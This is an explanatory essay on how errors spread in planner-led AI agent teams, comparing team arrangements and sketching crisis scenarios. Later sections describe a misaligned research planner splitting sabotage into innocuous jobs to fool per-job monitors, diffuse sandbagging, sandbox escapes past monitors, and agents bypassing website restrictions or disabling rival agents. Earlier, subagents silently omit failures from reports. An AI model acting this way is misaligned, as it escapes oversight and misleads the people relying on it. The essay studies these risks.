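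The chances multiply. Suppose a subagent in the payments investigation has a 40% chance of seeing the rejected certificate. If it does, it has a 50% chance of recognizing that this contradicts the briefing, and if it recognizes that, a 25% chance of reporting it. The chance that it spots and reports the flaw is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%.

If the planner accepts half of such reports, this subagent has a 2.5% chance of getting the briefing corrected. The percentages are invented, but real agents have failed at each of these steps in recent experiments.

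### Having the evidence

A subagent that sees only its briefing may have nothing to check it against. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested planners without web access that passed factual questions to subagents that could search. One question was when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, came out. The planner, GPT-5, told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015 and had no way of knowing the user had asked about a book.

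Planners made many such mistakes about things newer than their training data. When GPT-5 specified in a briefing what type of work a new book was, it was right at most 6% of the time. Teams that had to delegate every question averaged 66% on recent facts across four models and four sets of questions, compared with 75% for a single agent that did its own searches. On older facts, both scored 77%.

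Seeing the user's original question would help a subagent notice a bad briefing. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a planner that creates its own subagents, and includes a prompt that shows them the question "for reference" alongside the planner's assignment. But the prompt's guidelines instruct the subagent to focus on the assignment and finish immediately once it is done. They include no instructions for handling a conflict between the assignment and the question.

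### Recognizing a false premise

In another delegation run, GPT-5 asked a subagent for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is really a 2026 novel. The subagent's searches turned up the novel three times, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the planner gave that as its final answer.

Programming agents make a similar mistake with bug reports. People who report a bug often add their own theory of the cause, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that a wrong theory frequently misled the agents trying to fix the bug. The payments briefing is misleading in the same way.

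Models vary widely in how often they challenge a bad premise. The BullshitBench test consists of nonsensical questions, and Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that 88 model configurations clearly pushed back on between 2% and 91% of them. Before the second half of 2025, models typically accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Developers may use smaller, cheaper models as subagents, and some of these do badly. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that one small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of questions with a false premise. Comparable small models did much better, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

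The best recent models are very good at finding flaws they can detect by calculation. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, took 30 solvable mechanics problems and changed one value or assumption in each to make it impossible. Without being warned, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. A false briefing is often harder to catch, because it can be internally consistent. For example, a subagent told that "the network change broke payments" can only find out that this is false by looking at the servers.

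Telling agents to be suspicious can also make them object to sound briefings. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model given an ordinary prompt challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. Among nine subagents like that, at least one would object to nearly every briefing, so the planner would learn very little from their objections.

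### Noticing without reporting

Between them, three recent models in the mechanics test (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and then marked the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see what had happened, but a program that read only the status would miss the flaw, and a planner that receives a short summary could easily miss it too.

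The statuses that the form offered made a big difference. Yang and Wang retested four models with a form that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked what the defect was. Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 of 30 to all 30, but three of the four models solved fewer of the valid problems.

Subagents also leave their own difficulties out of their reports. In a study by Stojanovska and colleagues, one subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't say so, and the planner kept sending requests that ran into the same problem. When a site refused access to a page, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate. Telling subagents to report these failures helped only a little.

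A report can also be too weak to have any effect. In 14 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent expressed doubt with phrases such as "please verify", but nobody acted on it.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open-weight models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 8% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the internal activity still contained clear traces of the original middle step (Spain, in this example) when the model switched. The knowledge needed for an objection was apparently still there, though this doesn't prove that the model "believed" its first answer.

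The 8% figure came from Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that could see its own earlier answer. When the researchers hid that answer, the model gave in 89% of the time. The higher figure may be more relevant because a subagent normally reads its briefing before forming its own view.

### Is it wrong to defer to the planner?

Agents give extra weight to another agent that has authority. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a line of five agents planning a patient's treatment. The second agent proposed the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. The last two agents chose the correct plan in all ten runs, but they chose the wrong one in all ten when their instructions described the third agent as highly experienced. Those instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. Ten runs is a small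 sample, but a complete reversal is unlikely to be chance. A planner has authority even without such a description, because it assigns the work.

Still, it usually makes sense for subagents to follow the planner. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that help run buildings, found that specialist agents followed the planner's plan in 82.7% of cases and were considerably less accurate when they departed from it, even when the specialist was a larger model than the planner. Part of this gap may arise because agents depart from plans more often on hard tasks. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) varied the plans given to a programming agent across 21,120 runs. A standard plan improved the agent's results, but a poor plan made them worse than having no plan.

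If 95% of briefings are sound, as in the payments example, a subagent that routinely ignored them would do a lot of damage. But a subagent can follow a briefing and still object to it, for example by searching its part of the network as instructed and adding one line to its report about the rejected certificate.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Human groups often fail to mention such facts. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among candidates for student body president. They gave each member a misleading selection of the facts, but the group could find the best candidate by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. The groups tended to choose the candidate that most members had preferred at the start.

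Many later experiments found the same thing. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. The groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people run short of time and energy and prefer to mention facts that support the option they already like.

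*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic Frontier Red Team, August 2026) describes a hidden-profile test for AI agents. Groups of four discussed a decision with two options, such as a hire or an investment, and then voted. Facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts given to only one agent favoured the right one. In 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

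*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found that such groups go wrong because agents don't bring up decisive facts. On 18 hidden-profile tasks, groups running GPT-4.1 were right 3.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% when the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts at the start. This shows that the agents could use the decisive facts once they were shared. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

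Sometimes an agent hides its disagreement as well as its facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told their group with what they answered in private. In their mathematical model, a group can overturn a wrong majority only if agents who disagree stay silent less often than

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Here γ is the net rate at which seeing dissent moves agents toward the right answer, and a is the chance that an agent that goes along with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover only if agents withhold their dissent less than 55% of the time. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding. Models that reason at length before answering also withheld less, but they mostly shared evidence for their own answer and held back evidence against it.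 A subagent that has accepted the planner's theory may likewise report mostly the evidence that supports it.

These groups had no planner, so their scores don't apply directly to planner-led teams. But facts are divided similarly in those teams. Every subagent gets the briefing, while the certificate error may appear in only one subagent's material. If that subagent reports the error, the planner has a better chance of noticing the problem than any member of a discussion group, because it reads all the reports.

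### Which lone voice should the planner believe?

Anthropic's team also tested whether an agent can detect a liar. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

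A listener that gave less weight to anyone who disagreed with the rest would do better on this test, where the dissenter is the liar, but worse on the hidden-profile test, where the dissenter may have the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less sceptical of all claims will fix one problem but worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both, but it has to judge which claims deserve trust.

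A planner can judge a lone report partly by what it contradicts. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts observed about the same route, but a subagent that reports a rejected certificate contradicts only the planner's theory, and nothing that the other eight subagents saw. If the planner compared the report with their observations instead of its own conclusion, it would have no reason to dismiss it. This doesn't help against a liar who invents something that no other agent can see, so the planner would also have to check the certificate itself.

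Planners sometimes dismiss correct reports. When a subagent told its planner that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the planner decided that the correct year was 2022 and the subagent was wrong. Such cases appear to be rare, since Stojanovska and colleagues found that planners challenged at most 0.3% of correct answers. But these were answers to questions the planner had asked, and planners could be more likely to dismiss an objection to the question itself. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It found that when other agents agree on a wrong answer, they mislead a model that was right more often than agreement on a right answer corrects a model that was wrong.

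### Twenty chances to object

If each of 20 subagents has a 5% chance of spotting and reporting a flaw, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

This assumes that a flaw one subagent misses is no harder for the next to catch. Copies of one model often behave alike, and if all 20 catch the same flaws, the probability that at least one catches a given flaw stays at 5%. Real teams probably fall between these two cases. In every row of this table, a single subagent catches 5% of flaws on average.

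| Which flaws the subagents catch | Chance that at least one of 20 objects |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5% chance with any flaw | 64% |
| Each has a 10% chance with half of all flaws, none with the rest | 44% |
| Each has a 50% chance with a tenth of all flaws, none with the rest | 10% |
| All catch the same 5% of flaws | 5% |

The chance of an objection also depends on how the work is divided. If only one subagent's material includes the rejected certificate, the chance is 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%, however many other subagents there are.

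False alarms make objections harder to believe. Suppose each of the 20 independent subagents also objects to 1% of sound briefings. Then 18% of sound briefings would draw at least one objection. If 5% of briefings are bad, about 320 bad briefings and 1,730 sound ones would draw objections in 10,000 jobs. A planner that ignored every objection would be right five times out of six, but it would miss every flaw its subagents had caught. It can do much better if subagents include their evidence. The planner can check a certificate's expiry date in seconds, but a remark that the briefing "may be incomplete" gives it nothing to check.

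## Would a system without a central planner be safer?

Since subagents seldom correct a planner's mistakes, a developer might consider doing without the planner. Several agents can work as equals and share what they find, several can work separately while a program combines their answers, or one agent can do the whole job alone. Each of these designs removes the planner's briefing but also loses what a planner does well.

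### The case for a planner

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, first tried a system in which all agents were equals. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the agents claimed tasks through a shared file, using locks to avoid collisions. They often held the locks too long, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks helped, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided taking responsibility for hard problems.

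Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete them, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems, and in one test the agents spent nearly a week writing over a million lines of code for a web browser. This is a company's account of its own system, not a controlled comparison. But its engineers had expected planning to be too rigid, so they weren't looking for this result.

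A planner can also keep agents from working against each other. In one experiment Anthropic described in August 2026, three agents each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon began disabling one another's accounts and killing competing processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A planner that had handed out all three assignments would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict. It couldn't have helped if three different users had started the agents.

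When something goes wrong, an engineer can read a planner's decisions in order. According to Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns, this is easier than tracing a chain of events through agents that react to each other. A person can also stop the whole team by stopping the planner, provided the subagents really do stop with it. The drawback is that everything also halts if the planner crashes, whereas agents that share a store of notes carry on when one of them stops. Agents without a coordinator can keep responding to each other's notes indefinitely, so they need a time limit or some other stopping rule.

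### Five arrangements, six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put these arrangements through a controlled comparison. The researchers, from Google and MIT, first posted the study in December 2025, and the revised version covers 260 configurations. Each one combines a model, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) and one of five arrangements:

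- one agent working alone
- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins without a vote or any checking
- a planner that directs subagents and combines their results
- peers that debate and then vote
- a hybrid, in which a planner's subagents can also message each other

Most teams had three working agents. Every arrangement got the same tools, task instructions and total budget, so no team could do better just by using more tokens. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and newer ones have since replaced all of them.

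The researchers found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times as much as a single agent, compared with 7.8 times for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for planner-led teams.

On the study's average scores, independent agents failed 63% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Planner-led teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because their failure rate would then be above 100%.

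The 17.2 comes from an analysis of the text in the run records. It estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused along the way, whether or not the final answer was wrong. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the research, Kim and Liu (2026) describe amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes it sound much closer to a failure rate. In the researchers' statistical model, amplification didn't significantly predict success once they had accounted for other features of the teams.

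The records do contain simpler evidence that planners catch mistakes. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, 11.2% when they debated as peers and 8.3% when they had a planner. Contradictions also fell, from 16.8% with independent agents to 9.1% with a planner.

### Who catches the planner's errors?

In the comparison, the independent agents had no check of any kind, so the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 mostly shows that some checking is better than none. Kim and Liu call the planner a "validation bottleneck" because the subagents' work has to pass through it, which lets the planner catch their errors. The planner's own briefing doesn't go through a comparable check, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone would catch the planner's errors.

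Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, offers a mathematical explanation of why a central checker reduces amplification. The model assumes that subagents err independently and that the checker detects their errors at a steady rate. It has no term for the checker's own errors, but we can add one. Suppose subagents' mistakes would spoil 20% of jobs if nobody checked them, and the planner catches three quarters of these, leaving 5%. Suppose the planner also writes a wrong briefing in 5% of jobs, and each of those jobs fails. The team's failure rate is

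0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or about 9.8%.

That is less than half the failure rate without any checking, so this planner is well worth having. But its briefings cause about half of the remaining failures. If it caught 95% of its subagents' mistakes, the team would fail 6% of the time, and bad briefings would cause 84% of those failures.

The planner may not be an especially good checker either. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as planners on 400 tasks and had another model score how well each one divided the work, delegated it and merged the results. Merging consistently scored lowest, and that is the stage when a planner would have to notice that one of nine reports mentions a rejected certificate.

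*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analyses failures of planner-led systems in four kinds of work, including research and programming, and attributes them mainly to planners that lose track of the job as a whole. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams, a central planner misjudged how much of a job was finished and left every robot idle. A team without a central planner did better overall, though the researchers who designed that team also ran the comparison.

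One result from Kim and colleagues points the other way. When they mixed strong and weak models on web research, a weak planner with strong subagents beat a strong planner with weak subagents in all three companies' model families. The gaps were only two to five points on 100 questions, so chance could explain any one of them. A weak planner also differs from a mistaken one. If a weak planner simply passes the question on, strong subagents can still find the answer, but they would have more trouble if the planner gave them a confident false theory.

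Removing the planner doesn't remove every shared error, because peers also start from a common task description. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, errors in the shared input also badly hurt teams of interconnected peers. Yu and colleagues also showed mathematically that the spread of an error depends on how the agents are connected, where the error enters, and which agent's output becomes the answer. A single amplification figure for each arrangement is therefore not enough to determine which is safest.

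### The task matters more than the arrangement

Averaged over all the tasks, the arrangements that allowed some checking did about as well as a single agent. Planner-led teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and peers 47.7%, compared with 46.6% for single agents. But the results varied enormously between tasks. In this table, the last three columns show the change relative to a single agent's score.

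| Task | One agent succeeds | With a planner | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −41% | −70% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, planner-led teams did 19% worse than a single agent, and independent agents did 2% better. But this benchmark and the software one used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them mean little.

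Financial analysis is easy to divide among subagents because one can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, without either waiting for the other. The planner-led teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, which the study reports as a relative gain of 80.8%.

In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an object in steps, each of which changes the materials available for the next. When several agents split this work, each one has to learn what the others have just done. Across the study, planner-led teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, with no more tokens to use. The 70% loss was for independent agents, which couldn't communicate with each other, but teams with a planner still succeeded only half as often as a single agent.

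### When one agent is enough

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Three newer models fit this pattern on web research. GPT-5.2, which scored 45% alone, gained three points from the best team arrangement, while Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 34% to 48%. If the threshold holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more and more tasks. But it is a rough guide, because the study has only six benchmarks and the statistical term behind the threshold is no longer significant after correcting for results that come from the same benchmark.

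One agent also has a theoretical argument in its favor. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its original source. A planner's summary of a document can't tell a subagent more about the document than the document itself would. With equal reasoning budgets, one agent that made perfect use of its context window would therefore have the advantage. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required several reasoning steps. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the single agent uses its context poorly or when the team gets more computing power.

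Those two exceptions cover a lot of real work. The runs that Kim and colleagues compared averaged only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so they are weak evidence about jobs that last for days and overflow a context window. In SwarmBench, where budgets weren't equal, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24% alone and 33% as a planner, a role in which it could also call on other models.

For strong models, even extra computing power may not help much. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested delegation, parallel runs and messages between agents on machine-learning projects. Three parallel runs produced a better best attempt than one run, but the system was worse at picking its best attempt, so the final submissions were about as good as those from one run.

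A single agent can misunderstand a task just as a planner can. But it reads the evidence itself instead of a subagent's summary, and the user can see that its conclusion is only one opinion. If it wrongly blames the network for the failed payments, the engineer doesn't also receive nine reports that seem to support that conclusion.

### What agents do when they choose their own work

In an August 2026 study, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws and those that did not communicate found 21.

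The group's advantage was smaller than it looks. It used 27 million tokens, while the separate agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found about ten flaws and the separate agents found about three. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger group missed.

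Neither side had an AI planner, but a fixed assignment limits a search the way a planner's division of the work does. The separate agents couldn't find flaws outside their directories, just as the nine payments subagents can't find a certificate that isn't in the network. The arbiter also shows that a team can have a central check without a central planner.

The other large experiment appointed a leader in some groups. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some were only told to form teams, some had set roles such as programming or artistic direction, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments the other agents were supposed to take. These prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, two older models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them, while newer models merged most of theirs.

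This is weak evidence against planners. If every game is bad, it's hard to tell which arrangement worked best. The CEO was also only a title in a prompt, whereas Cursor gave its planners and workers entirely different jobs, which may be why a hierarchy helped there.

Agents without a planner can do impressive work if something else guides them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent chose its own next task. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

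Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests used to check the agents' code, because with poor tests the agents would have solved the wrong problem. A mistake in those tests could have misled all 16 agents as thoroughly as a bad briefing. The agents also got stuck when compiling Linux, since they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by, in effect, dividing the work himself. He used an existing compiler for most of the files, so that each agent worked on different bugs.

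Peers are also less vulnerable to the loss of one agent. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents share a store of messages and no planner assigns jobs. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that failed at every step, but the eighth published nothing. An agent that confidently posted a false cause for the payment failures would be a harder test, because all the others could read the claim.

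### Choosing an arrangement

A central planner is the best choice when a job divides into parts that barely affect one another and someone can check the combined result against the original request. Financial analysis is the clearest example. Peer agents suit searches where nobody knows where to look and each finding can be judged on its own evidence, such as a hunt for security flaws. A single agent is better for work where each step depends on the last, and for anything it can already do reliably.

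Finding out why payments are failing is a search of this second kind, and current planners are bad at it. On SwarmBench's root-cause tasks, where teams explain a failure from logs and other system data, the best planner's teams scored 10%. A sensible engineer would probably start by having one agent read the payment server's error messages. If that agent found nothing, several others could each choose where to search and post what they found. If one of them found the expired certificate and the company then had to replace similar certificates on 200 other servers, a planner would be more useful.

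## When could one planner's failure become a catastrophe?

If the payments planner blames the network, the company loses sales until someone finds the expired certificate. Most planner failures will be about that bad. To kill many people or do lasting damage to a country, agents would have to carry out a bad plan on a large scale, before anyone could stop them, in a setting where mistakes are hard to undo.

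### What makes a bad plan dangerous

A wrong belief does more damage when more agents act on it and when people are slow to stop them. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A team of 200 subagents, each taking one action a minute, would have taken 33,600 actions by then.

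Ordinary software has already caused losses at this speed. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

If a mistake causes only reversible damage, such as a loss of money that investors can replace, people can still catch it afterwards. But a check has to work before the agents act when the damage would be irreversible, as in a missile strike. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

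The danger also grows if many institutions rely on the same planner model. Suppose 100 banks each use a planner that misjudges a certain kind of emergency 1% of the time. On average, one bank misjudges each emergency. If the planners err independently, ten or more banks will fail together only about once in 13 million emergencies. If they all run the same model and always make the same mistakes, all 100 will fail about once in 100 emergencies. The average number of failures is the same, but a country can cope with one failed bank much more easily than with 100.

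*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "monoculture collapse". The guide, written for organisations that run teams of agents, warns that agents that are individually safe may not be safe together.

### A mistaken planner in a military crisis

Suppose a general staff asks a planner whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or preparations for war. The planner decides they are preparations for war. It assigns satellite pictures, intercepted messages, fuel purchases and rail traffic to four separate subagents, and asks each to find signs of the coming attack. Much of an exercise looks the same as the early stages of an invasion, so each subagent will probably find some signs. The commander then reads that four kinds of evidence agree.

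Acting on this mistake can make it come true. If the commander mobilizes, the neighbour may mobilize in response, and the next reports will contain real evidence of hostile preparations. A planner could also make the opposite and equally dangerous error of explaining away a real attack as an exercise, as Israeli officers did in 1973 and 2023.

How much harm a planner's failure causes depends largely on whether someone has the time and information to disagree. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could check the satellite report against the radar. If a planner had merged both into a single assessment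 that an attack was likely, he would have had much less reason to doubt it.

A good planner could also prevent a war. It could check far more sources in ten minutes than a tired staff, and might spot the innocent explanation first. The danger is greatest if leaders come to depend on its summary and give themselves less time to decide.

### A misled planner in a power grid

Suppose a planner helps to run a regional power grid, and an attacker feeds it false readings that show the northern lines close to overload. The planner tells subagents at 40 substations to move power to the southern lines. Each subagent confirms that the change is safe for its own substation, but together the 40 changes overload the southern lines. A subagent that looked at the wider grid would see the same false readings and conclude that the planner was right.

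People have made a similar mistake without any attacker. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without warning. The operators saw no alarms on their screens, so they discounted phone calls from neighbouring companies about trouble on the lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon, according to the joint task force that investigated the blackout.

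The grid also had defences that didn't depend on the control room. Automatic switches disconnected lines and generators before they burned out. This spread the blackout, but it also let most customers get power back within days. The same switches would limit the damage from a misled planner, so a large blackout is more likely than a ruined grid. The failure could still become a catastrophe if the planner also controlled the protective equipment, or if it ran many neighbouring grids and misdirected them all at once. Hospitals and water systems can manage without outside power for a while, but not for weeks.

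*Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and when the stakes are higher. It lists critical infrastructure, finance and AI safety research as examples of high-stakes settings.

### A planner with its own aims in AI research

AI safety research is on that list partly because AI companies now use their models to help build and test the next ones. A flaw in a planner that runs this work could pass to its successor, which might then become the planner for thousands of other organizations.

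Suppose training has left a research planner with an aim its developers didn't intend, and the planner tries to pass that aim on to the next model. If it directly ordered a subagent to help, it would probably fail, because the subagent might refuse or a monitor might flag the message. But the planner could divide the work into routine jobs that are harmful only in combination. One subagent might filter training data by a rule, another might adjust how a test is scored, and a third might remove test questions that the planner describes as duplicates.

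People can work this way on a very large scale. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium for the atomic bomb. Most of them didn't know what their work was for, though their managers did.

A monitor that looks at one job at a time has little chance against such a plan. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary jobs. If a harmful project consists of ten jobs that all look ordinary, the chance of at least one flag is

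1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or about 9.6%.

An honest project with ten jobs has the same 9.6% chance of being flagged, so a flag doesn't help a reviewer tell the two apart. To find the problem, someone has to look at the jobs together and ask why the planner wanted all of them.

Splitting the work also creates difficulties for the planner. It has to write every briefing, and the briefings stay in the record unless it can alter them. The parts have to fit together after honest subagents have changed them, and researchers may test the finished model in ways the planner didn't expect. A simpler form of sabotage is to do slightly poor work on many safety projects, which Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging". It requires no secret project, and reviewers could easily mistake it for ordinary mediocrity.

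The damage a planner could do this way depends on how much of the research people still direct. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that people steered or contributed to about 88% of its code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code. This involvement is a real obstacle to a hidden plan, but the figure doesn't measure how closely people checked the changes. A person who asks for a test to be tidied up has steered the change, even if a planner chose which questions to remove. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

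METR, a research organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the report concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running outside their developer's control, but couldn't make one hard to shut down. METR's assessment excluded indirect ways of undermining human control, which would probably include a planner quietly weakening safety research.

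In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

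### One AI at the head of a large workforce

Some writers expect single AI systems to run entire companies. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive. One person can't follow the work of nearly 200,000 employees, but thousands of copies could, all with the same understanding of the company's goals. Such central planning would also spread any error in that understanding to every department, and remove the managers who might have challenged head office.

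Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry about who would control such a workforce. Seizing a country has always required help from many people, and soldiers and officials can refuse. A leader with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer people. The paper also warns that someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to them before a government adopts it.

In the case of the obedient workforce, the danger would come from the user. The planner would do what the user wanted, and it might make no mistakes and have no aims of its own. Subagents that refuse harmful orders could restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, but they would have little reason to refuse if the planner divided the work into parts that each looked harmless.

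### What recent evidence shows about planners

The UK institute's December 2026 study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct evidence on whether people could catch a planner working against them. It found that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one experiment, they told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

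That model refused to try in 64% of its runs, even though the institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer model escaped unnoticed 32% of the time, so the rate hasn't risen steadily with newer models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment measures how well models can escape when told to, and gives little indication of how often they would try without being told to.

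Another result from the study may matter more for planners. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes. A planner with that ability could work out more of its plan without recording it in its written reasoning, and reviewers would have to infer the unwritten parts from its briefings.

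Most of the misbehaviour that companies have found looks more like excessive determination than a secret plan. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude went around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, a model sent a made-up tip to a police form about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the model was trying to finish its assigned task in the cases Anthropic described.

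Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of these cases. The cases are therefore relevant to mistaken planners, which can leave a limit out of a briefing. A subagent with an incomplete briefing will do little harm if it stops when it meets an obstacle, but it may do a lot if it keeps looking for a way around. The cases are weak evidence that planners have aims of their own.

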